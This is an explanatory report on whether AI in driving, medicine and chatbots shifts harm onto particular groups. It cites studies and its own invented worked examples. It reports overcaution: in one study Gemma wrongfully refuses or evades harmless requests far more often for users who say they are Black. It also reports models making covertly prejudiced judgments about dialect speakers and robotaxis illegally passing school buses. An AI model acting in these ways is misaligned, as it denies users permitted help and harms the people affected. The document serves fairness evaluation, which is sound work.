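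Illegally passing a stopped bus is a near-miss, so even a reliable violation rate would not measure injuries. If Waymo's cars passed stopped buses ten times as often as human drivers, the risk of injury there would rise unless each pass was at most a tenth as dangerous as a human driver's. Waymo told NHTSA that its sensors could still detect people while a car passed a bus. A slow car with sensors covering every direction may well be less dangerous than one driven at full speed by a distracted person, but nobody has measured the difference.

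There are no reports of a child being hurt in any of these incidents, but the incidents are too few to show that the risk is acceptably low. Schools in Austin and Atlanta had documented 32 by late January. By the rule of three, 32 incidents without an injury rule out only an injury risk above about 9 percent per incident, and a much smaller risk would still be unacceptable.

On January 23, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. No bus was involved. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street full of children at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area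 of a school*, 2026). Human drivers also hit children who run out from behind parked cars, so a single case cannot show whether a human driver would have posed more or less risk.

Whether harm has shifted also depends on which children the evaluator counts. Suppose human drivers would injure 20 child pedestrians, one of them at a school bus, and driverless cars would injure five, three at school buses. Child pedestrians overall would be much safer, but children who ride the bus could be worse off if they rarely walk along other roads. The evaluator would have to track bus riders separately and count their injuries away from the bus as well as beside it.

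The violations do establish a hazard. Waymo identified a fault that made its cars illegally pass school buses, which clearly endangers children crossing the road. Koopman calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot" in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, and argues that it matters even before anyone is hurt. The fault was in every car that ran the software. Koopman reports that only about 2 percent of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again, but a fine does not correct a software fault. Waymo could have suspended service around school hours while it tested the fix, without first proving that children's injury risk had risen.

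## Medical AI and differences between patient groups

A hospital can show the same scan to a doctor and an AI model, then count, for each group of patients, the illnesses that only the model catches and those that only the doctor catches. Nobody can make this kind of comparison in driving, because a human driver and a computer can't go through the same moment of traffic. Two of the best-known studies of bias in medical AI instead compared groups of patients with each other, which can reveal a disparity but not a harm shift. Large breast-screening studies published in 2025 and 2026 compared AI with ordinary care. Screening with AI found more cancers in nearly every group analyzed, but the studies could still have failed to detect a rise in missed cancers in a small group.

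### One threshold for everyone

Suppose the harms in the invented example are missed diagnoses of a disease that affects one in ten people in each group. Doctors used to miss 900 of group A's 9,000 cases and 200 of group B's 1,000. The hospital now uses a model to score every patient from 0 to 100 and tests those who score 50 or more.

| Score | Sick, group A | Sick, group B | Healthy, group A | Healthy, group B |
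|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 8,460 | 740 | 4,050 | 270 |
| 40 to 49 | 270 | 150 | 4,050 | 360 |
| Below 40 | 270 | 110 | 72,900 | 8,370 |

The hospital misses every sick patient who scores below 50, which means 540 people in A and 260 in B. Total error has fallen if false alarms are as common as before, but the share of B's cases that go undiagnosed has risen from 20 to 26 percent. The threshold is the same for everyone, but sick members of B tend to score lower, perhaps because the model learned mostly from A's records or because B's chronic illnesses disguise the symptoms.

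A developer who looks for the threshold with the fewest total errors will mostly fit it to A, which has nine tenths of the cases. Lowering the threshold to 40 for everyone would reduce missed cases to 380 but add 4,410 false alarms. Lowering it only for B would cut B's missed cases to 110, well below the baseline of 200, and add 360 false alarms.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

A model can also miss sick people because it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3 percent. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the sample included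 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The algorithm used future health costs as a proxy for need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, even a perfect forecast of costs would understate how much care Black patients need. An evaluator who checked only the cost forecasts could see total error fall while more sick Black patients went without help.

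Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The study is strong evidence of a disparity, but it does not establish that the algorithm shifted harm onto Black patients, because both figures describe the algorithm and not how hospitals chose patients before they had it. If the number of places stayed the same, even the biased algorithm improved Black patients' chances if doctors had given them 10 percent of the places, but took places away from them if doctors had given them 30 percent.

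### Underdiagnosis from chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models to recognize chest X-rays that show no disease, using three public collections with 707,626 images. They then measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labels healthy. In a triage system, those patients would wait longer to see a doctor.

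In the largest collection, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It was often worse for people who belonged to two of these groups at once. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were skewed toward calling them healthy rather than just less accurate for them. The invented model similarly gives group B low scores.

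The pattern differed in the smallest collection, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although the test data for the over-80s included only 37 X-rays labeled as showing no disease. The results also depended on the measure. Among patients whom a model had labeled healthy, younger people were less likely than older people to be ill, because illness was less common among young patients overall.

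Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared the models' results between patient groups, but not with the care each group received before. Their data could hardly have supported the second comparison, because software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist missed a disease, it was labeled absent, so radiologists would appear to miss almost nothing when judged by those labels. The researchers point out that doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, and that the models may have learned the bias from them.

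Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that learns from images and text together. Its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

### Breast screening in 2025 and 2026

The strongest comparison with ordinary care is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

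The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is just below the trial's non-inferiority margin, a 20 percent rise.

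Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 percent without AI to 80.5 percent with it, and the rise was consistent across age and breast density. This is limited reassurance, because a group's sensitivity can improve without any fall in its interval cancers. The published rates imply roughly 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, against 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78 percent. Most of the rise therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms.

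The trial was too small to detect a moderate rise in interval cancers in one group. A group that made up a tenth of participants would have had about nine interval cancers under ordinary screening. Even if AI had doubled that number, the trial would have detected the increase less than half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent rise, researchers would need about 114,000 women from that group in each arm, more than the whole trial enrolled.

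A larger German study had no random assignment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women whose radiologists chose, one mammogram at a time, whether to use the AI. After adjusting for those choices, the researchers found that AI raised the detection rate by 17.6 percent, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. They also divided women by age, breast density and whether it was their first screening:

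| Group | Change in detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | +19.0% | −4.6% to +48.5% |
| Later screening | +17.9% | +4.4% to +33.1% |
| Dense breasts | +18.7% | −0.5% to +41.4% |
| Nondense breasts | +16.6% | +1.9% to +33.4% |
| Aged 50–59 | +12.1% | −3.6% to +30.5% |
| Aged 60–69 | +22.6% | +5.5% to +42.4% |

Three of the intervals include zero, but none extends past a 5 percent fall, so a large loss of detection in any of these six groups is unlikely. However, more than half of the added detections were of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 8 percent, with an interval from a 4 percent fall to a 21 percent rise.

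Eisemann and colleagues also considered what would happen if radiologists no longer read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still be 16.7 percent higher than without AI. But radiologists in the study found 45 cancers in mammograms with that tag, and this approach would miss cancers like these. An evaluator would need to know whether those 45 cancers were concentrated in one group of women.

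The best American evidence on race comes from ASSURE, a before-and-after study of 579,583 screening exams at 109 sites. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, most of them employees of the company that makes the software, found that detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 exams. The study was large enough to detect a change in this rate in each of its main racial and breast-density groups, and the rate rose by 20 to 23 percent in all of them. The number of women whom doctors recalled for further tests rose too, by different amounts:

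| Group | Added cancers found per 1,000 exams | Added recalls per 1,000 exams | Added recalls per added cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.23 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Black | 0.91 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Hispanic | 0.73 | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| Other | 0.96 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, so Hispanic women seem to have had more unnecessary tests for a smaller gain. The differences between racial groups could be due to chance, since they were not statistically significant after adjustment for age, breast density and the radiologist. The study also had no comparison group during the same months. Its main outcomes were detection and recalls, which do not directly measure missed cancers.

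Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did measure them. They ran Google's model on old mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and used 39 months of follow-up to find cancers that screening had missed. The model caught 54.1 percent of all cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. Results were similar across most groups by age, ethnicity, neighborhood deprivation and breast density, but the model failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 percentage points in two groups. In the most deprived tenth of neighborhoods, its sensitivity was 7 points higher than the human reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. For women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower. At the study's average cancer rate,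 the 1,132 women in that group would have about 20 cancers, so the gap is roughly one cancer.

The same study simulated replacing the second human reader with AI. This arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. A trial like MASAI cannot produce such counts because each mammogram goes through only one kind of screening. To check for a harm shift, an evaluator would sort both sets of women by group. If one ethnic group accounted for 15 of the 40 newly missed cancers and 10 of the 231 newly found, it would have five fewer cancers detected, even though the total detected rose by 191.

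A much larger British trial, EDITH, began in November 2026 and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them receive AI-supported screening and interval cancers are as common as in the NHS data, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent rise in these cancers in any group that makes up at least a fifth of participants, but many ethnic minorities are smaller than that.

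### When a model uses group membership

Developers often give a medical model each patient's age, sex or race, assuming that more information can only help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose testing this assumption for every group. The developer trains a second, generic model without the group information and compares the two. Each group should do at least as well with the personalized model as with the generic one. It should also do at least as well as it would if its members reported belonging to another group.

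A small invented case from the paper shows how a group can fail the first test:

| Patients | Number | True condition | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Healthy | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Sick | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Sick | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Healthy | 0 | 0 |

The generic model calls everyone healthy and makes 50 errors. The personalized model makes only 24, but all of them are false alarms for young women, whom the generic model classified correctly. The cause is the model's simple form. It starts every patient at a score *c*, adds *f* for women and *y* for young people, and predicts disease if the result is above zero. To be right about the other three groups, it needs *c* + *y* > 0, *c* + *f* > 0 and *c* < 0. A young woman's score is then

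*c* + *f* + *y* = (*c* + *f*) + (*c* + *y*) − *c* > 0

so the model has to call her sick. A model of this form must get at least one of the four groups wrong, and it makes the fewest total errors by getting the smallest group wrong.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested personalized models on six real clinical datasets. In four of them, personalizing with a standard method for building clinical models significantly increased errors for at least one group. Most of these losses were not harm shifts, because the standard method reduced overall error in new patients in only one of the six datasets. Training a separate model for each group reduced overall error in five datasets, but in four of those five, at least one group's error rose.

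The clearest case is a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex as inputs reduced overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1 percent, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category. The test set had only about 400 patients, so each increase may represent very few people. The baseline was also a generic model that didn't use race or sex, rather than a doctor's judgment. The result would indicate a harm shift only if the hospital would otherwise have used the generic model and the added errors led to worse care.

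### New errors after an update

An updated model can make fewer errors in total and still fail patients whom the old version served well. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who relies on a model to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The model is 95 percent accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these mistakes and continues to trust the model.

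Their compatibility score measures how many of the old version's correct answers survive an update:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A high overall compatibility score can hide new errors concentrated in one group. Suppose the doctor has 10,000 patients, 2,000 of them elderly. The old version makes 500 errors, including 20 about elderly patients, and the new one makes 200, all about elderly patients. At least 180 of those 200 errors are new, so the new version could be right about as many as 9,320 of the 9,500 patients the old version got right, an overall compatibility of 98 percent. For elderly patients, compatibility would be at most 1,800 out of 1,980, or 91 percent, and the error rate would rise from 1 to 10 percent. An evaluator should therefore calculate the score for each group, which is easy because both versions can run on the same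 records.

Bansal and colleagues retrained models on 5,000 examples instead of 200. One model that predicted hospital deaths became better at ranking patients by risk, but kept only 40 percent of its earlier correct answers. In a separate experiment, online workers played a game with an AI adviser whose accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent halfway through. When the update introduced new errors, the workers did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust the advice.

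A developer can discourage new errors by adding a penalty during training for each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty preserved more correct answers with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a larger penalty is likely to make the new version less accurate because the new version has to imitate the old one more closely. The penalty protects patients whom the old version served well but doesn't help those it already failed.

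Changing a model's threshold is also an update. When Kelly and colleagues tested Google's model at two London screening services without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for recall, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. Any cancers missed because of the change would be in women who score between the old and new thresholds. Human readers found 73 cancers during the whole test, too few to show whether one group bore more of that risk.

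### Equalizing by making a group worse

In the invented hospital, lowering group B's threshold to 40 means that 11 percent of B's cases and 6 percent of A's are missed. These rates would still violate a rule requiring them to be equal. The hospital could comply by raising A's threshold until 11 percent of A's cases were also missed, but A's missed cases would then rise from 540 to 990, 90 more than doctors missed before the hospital used the model. Total missed cases would return to 1,100, compared with 650 if the hospital had changed only B's threshold.

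This is the "levelling down" that critics of fairness methods object to. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that equalizing missed cases and false alarms at the same time can require a developer to randomize some results. This deliberately makes the model worse for a group, and they doubt that it is ethically desirable. They also see practical problems with separate thresholds. Estimates for small groups are unreliable, the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute, and people do not always report their race consistently.

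The objection is weaker when care is scarce, because one group can gain places only if another loses them, as when a hospital moves someone up a queue. If the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a fixed number of places, correcting it would reduce the share going to patients who are not Black from 82.3 to 53.5 percent. They would have 35 percent fewer places, but those places would go to sicker people. This defense does not apply to errors that benefit no other patient, such as misreading a mammogram.

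Suriyakumar and colleagues propose giving the generic model's predictions to each group that does worse with personalization and letting the others keep the personalized ones, which avoids levelling down. In the kidney study, this would undo the added errors for both groups of men without affecting anyone else. Developers could also choose the best of several models for each group, but the winner's curse would inflate some of the apparent gains. A separate model for Black women in the kidney study seemed to cut their error rate by 33 percentage points.

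## Language models, safety filters and the users they affect

Content filters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, work much like the hospital's scoring model. A filter scores a user's request or the model's answer for signs of harm and blocks anything above a threshold. The hospital's model scored sick members of group B too low, whereas a filter can score harmless text by or about a minority too high. Developers also train models to avoid harmful answers. This training can have similar effects without a separate filter.

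Safety measures can leave a user worse off in three ways. The model may refuse a harmless request (wrongful refusal), protect the user less well from harmful answers (weaker protection), or answer less accurately or helpfully (poorer answers). Suppose the harms in the invented example come from a chatbot, and the AI system is a new version of it with stricter safety training. A refusal or poor answer counts as a harm only if it does as much damage as a harmful answer.

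| Harms per 1,000 users | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 8 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Poor answers | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

A safety test that counted only harmful answers would show a 58 percent fall, from 840 to 350, with both groups better off. By that measure, group B simply gains less than group A. The harm shift appears when the evaluator also counts refusals and poor answers, which rise by 10 per 1,000 in group B while harmful answers fall by 4.

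### Early filters and African-American English

Researchers first measured this kind of side effect in models that predate chatbots. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and all four reduced its toxic output. The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets in African-American English and on the same tweets rewritten in standard American English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English. As the researchers strengthened one of the methods, the ratio rose to almost 400.

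That figure comes from an extreme setting, but the same pattern appeared in milder ones. With another method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on standard English tweets and 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Crowdworkers also compared detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with GPT-2's, and found that the detoxified models' continuations went off topic more often when the tweet was in African-American English.

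Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled examples that detoxification relies on. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a minority as a sign of toxicity.

DeepMind researchers found a similar pattern when they removed toxic documents from a model's training data. In their strictest version, described by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, only 22 percent of the documents remained. They gave the models tweets to continue and estimated the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic, according to an automatic classifier:

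| | African-American English | White-aligned English | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 1.22 |
| After filtering | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.57 |

Protection improved for both dialects. The absolute improvement was larger for African-American English, even though the ratio rose. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each model and dialect. They also saw less toxicity in both dialects, and no clear difference between the two.

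Filtering increased the model's prediction errors for every group studied, with the largest increases for African-American English and text about marginalized groups. Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group in the test, but its predictions for that text worsened the most. An evaluator who checked only the groups for which the original model performed badly would have missed this.

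Prediction errors can also understate the damage. Welbl and colleagues proved a limit on how much a filter applied to a finished model can raise its loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If the filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text, the loss on a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) rises by at most

−ln(ε) ÷ *n*

A filter that blocked 99 percent of 100-token texts about women would therefore raise the loss on those texts by no more than 4.6 ÷ 100 = 0.046 per token. The original model's loss was already 0.76 higher for African-American English than for white-aligned English, so a rise of 0.046 would look trivial.

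Both studies compared models before and after a safety measure, which makes them more useful for detecting a harm shift than most later work. They found that the same groups got better protection but poorer text. Neither shows whether speakers of African-American English were worse off on balance, because perplexity does not measure harm to a person.

### Overt and covert prejudice

Later models learned to speak politely about minorities, but that did not remove the prejudice from their judgments. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed models a text in African-American or standard American English and asked what its writer was like, without mentioning race. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. One comparison was between GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained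 with human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers. The researchers scored the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Asked about a writer of African-American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Difference | 1.37 | 2.08 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap grew only because the overt stereotypes improved, while the change in the covert ones was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison therefore does not show that human feedback made covert prejudice worse, but a developer who tested only for overt prejudice would have overestimated the improvement.

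Covert prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African-American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants already found guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with African-American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. These figures have no human baseline. Human listeners also judge speakers of African-American English more harshly, so an evaluator would have to give the same texts to judges or jurors to learn whether a model would add to the harm.

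*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. They showed more bias against African-American English when they saw both tweets of a pair together than when they rated each one separately. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants compares them side by side, so testing the model on single applications could understate the bias.

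Naming the dialect made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. The researchers also trained models to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they rated them side by side.

Averaging over different tasks can also conceal a disparity. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world on housing decisions. The models favored standard Nigerian English most when assessing formal applications from tenants, and penalized it most when assessing neighbors and roommates. Averaging the two results could cancel out much of the difference.

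### Refusals, protection and quality in newer models

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) measured all three effects on users in one experiment. It had Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African-American English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English.

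| | Refusals, percentage points | Similarity to Wikipedia | Negativity of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he is Black | +7.5 | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| Says he is Singaporean | −1.8 | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| Writes in African-American English | +0.6 | −0.003 | +0.006 |
| Writes in Singlish | −3.5 | +0.007 | +0.016 |

The baseline is a user who says he is white in the first two rows and a request in standard English in the last two. The refusal figures are for Gemma only, because Qwen never refused.

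The refusals were the largest effect and almost certainly wrongful, since completing a sentence from an encyclopedia is rarely dangerous. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. A search for outright refusals would have missed nearly all of the difference, and might have suggested that white users fared worst, because the white profile received 15 of the 38.

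Stating any identity greatly increased Gemma's evasions, which seems to explain much of the effect that Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". They use the term for the low refusal rates for dialect, meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. Gemma received about 2,200 requests in each version. It evaded 95 when the user wrote in standard English without a profile, 630 when he said he was Black, and 848 across the white and Singaporean profiles combined. It evaded 116 requests in African-American English, slightly more than in standard English, and only Singlish reduced the number, to 16.

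The evidence of weaker protection is less convincing. Answers to dialect users were slightly more negative, but a more negative answer can also be more informative. When asked about a former congressman, the models told dialect users that he had been convicted of corruption, but mentioned vague "legal trouble" to users who stated a minority identity. The differences in the answers' similarity to Wikipedia are also tiny. The dialect prompts may not represent how people write, because they used a single invented instruction for each dialect.

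Haq and Saldías summarize an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions. The models both answered less accurately and wrongly withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

All of these results compare groups using the same model, so they show disparities between groups but not whether harm shifted from one group to another. The models are also much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

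### Answers that are unsafe only for some users

None of these experiments varied the user's age or mental health, although the same answer can be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. A plan for a three-day fast may suit a healthy adult and harm someone with an eating disorder. A classifier that scores only the text would score the plan the same in both cases.

To detect this, an evaluator could have clinicians rate each answer twice, first knowing only the question and then also knowing the user's circumstances. Suppose they rate 1,000 answers from an old model and 1,000 from its replacement, which gives fuller advice:

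| Answers rated unsafe, per 1,000 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| For a typical adult | 20 | 10 |
| For a user with an eating disorder | 60 | 90 |

In these invented results, the usual safety score improves by half while the danger to the vulnerable users rises by half. Testers should give the model the same question both times, because many users never mention their condition.

The evaluator should also test how the model responds when users disclose a vulnerability, such as an eating disorder. The model could give safer advice, or it could refuse to discuss food at all. If disclosure leads to more refusals, as Gemma's results suggest it sometimes does, users have a reason to conceal the information the model needs to protect them.

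### Comparing successive models group by group

The most direct comparison of successive models covers the people they write about rather than their users. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 completions from 15 OpenAI models and configurations, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The models completed openings such as "Women can" or "Why are women so", along with versions about men and about people in general. Sexual violence was a frequent theme in the early models' completions, especially those about women, but had disappeared by GPT-4.

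Wyer and colleagues argue that the discrimination changed form instead of disappearing, a change they call "harm laundering". Toxicity scores showed no growing difference between women and men. But on a classifier that measures regard, or how respectfully a text portrays a group, the difference tended to be larger in newer models. Its correlation with release date was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.81.

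That statistic measures the size of the difference but not its direction. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the difference grew from 0.016 to 0.078 but also reversed, and GPT-4 wrote less negatively about women than about men. A larger difference therefore does not mean women became worse off.

Human reviewers provide further evidence of improvement. One classifier flagged 22 percent of GPT-2's completions about women as sexist while the toxicity classifier rated them harmless. Reviewers confirmed 77 percent of a sample of such completions as demeaning or stereotyping, which implies that the toxicity classifier missed sexism in about 17 percent of GPT-2's completions about women. For GPT-4, the classifiers disagreed in this way on only 5.5 percent of completions, and reviewers confirmed none of those they checked. These rates are rough because reviewers checked only 62 disputed completions across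 all the models.

The results for GPT-5 are harder to interpret. Breast cancer came up in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of the 10,000 about women. The reviewers found nothing offensive in the completions they read, and Wyer and colleagues see the omission itself as the harm. But the prompts were not health questions, so the result does not show that a woman who asked about breast cancer would get a worse answer. Several other differences between completions about women and men also shrank when the researchers added general instructions like those deployed chatbots have.

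GPT-5 refused 11.52 percent of the prompts about women and 0.59 percent of those about men. Many of these refusals may be right, since a prompt like "Why are women so" invites a stereotype. An evaluator would have to judge each prompt before counting its refusal as wrongful.

Comparing versions is easier for language models than for cars or hospitals, because both versions can answer the same prompts. Suppose that on prompts from group B, the new version causes harm in 10 cases per 1,000 where the old one did not, and avoids it in 4 where the old one did. The rate rises by 6 per 1,000, as in the invented example. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, the evaluator needs

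*n* = 7.84 × (0.010 + 0.004 − 0.006²) ÷ 0.006² ≈ 3,000 prompts

Separate samples would require about 9,800 prompts for each version. Prompts are cheap, so a minority's small size is a weak reason for leaving it out. It is harder to find prompts that resemble what its members ask. Three thousand variations on one sentence would produce a result that looks precise but doesn't represent those members' requests.

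A developer could publish this comparison in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The card would need to list the old and new rates of harmful answers, wrongful refusals and poor answers for each group.

The review by Rismani and colleagues cannot show how often developers do this, because it covers academic papers and its database search ended in August 2023. It does show that developers had little research to draw on. Seven ethical principles, including the avoidance of harm, together accounted for only about a tenth of the 791 measures. The reviewed papers also offered little guidance on what results should lead a developer to change a model or delay its release.

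### What incident reports can count

Reports of actual harm avoid the problem of artificial prompts. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to analyze 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog covering all kinds of AI. They identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, which receive far more attention in risk assessments.

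Bogucka and colleagues report that harm was amplified up to three times for people with certain combinations of traits: adolescent girls, lower-class people of color and upper-class political elites. In an experiment on hiring, *ABLEIST* (2025) found that testing one identity at a time hid stronger bias against disabled candidates who also belonged to other marginalized groups.

The threefold figure is not a threefold risk. The number of incidents on record for a group depends on several things besides risk:

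incidents recorded = people exposed × risk per person × share of harms recorded

The database contains only reported harms. If newspapers reported 60 of 100 harms to politicians from faked videos, but only 20 of 1,000 harms to warehouse workers from scheduling software, the database would contain three times as many harms to politicians, although workers suffered ten times as many. Uneven reporting may also explain why political elites are prominent in the real data. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), another analysis of the database, warns that its figures do not represent all AI harms.

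Incident counts are still useful for deciding what to test. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children. Damage to dignity or identity was the most common type of harm, with 475 cases, followed by psychological harm with 409. Physical and health harms accounted for 85. A child-safety test that covered only dangerous instructions would miss most of the reported harms.

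### What providers and deployers can measure

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues propose different duties for providers, the companies that supply models, and deployers, the companies that build products with them. A provider often does not know who will use its model, while a deployer may know its users but not how the model was made. A company that is both has both sets of duties.

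Providers can study which biases remain after training and whether safeguards still work after a customer modifies the model. They can also disclose which deployers use the model and for what. This matters because the same model may be used to assess one person's applications for a job, a loan and an apartment, and its bias could count against them each time. Raman and colleagues do not ask providers to guarantee equal results for every group, since the right standard depends on the use.

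Deployers can measure how their products affect people. Raman and colleagues want them to collect information on users' social groups, disclose how the product personalizes its answers, and test it in the setting where people use it. They acknowledge that data on social groups can endanger some users, including non-citizens and queer people, and recommend keeping it separate and restricting access.

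They also sort evaluations by who performs them, when, and whether the data come from real use:

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Company, artificial data | Benchmarks | Simulations |
| Outsiders, artificial data | Bug bounties | Public red teaming |
| Company, real data | Historical data | A/B tests |
| Outsiders, real data | Compliance audits | Incident reports |

In public red teaming, volunteers try to provoke harmful answers. An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest, so it is the only entry in the table that directly provides a baseline from real users during the same period. Incident reports work worst for harms that users do not notice. For example, someone who receives a vaguer answer because of their dialect will rarely know that another user received a better one.

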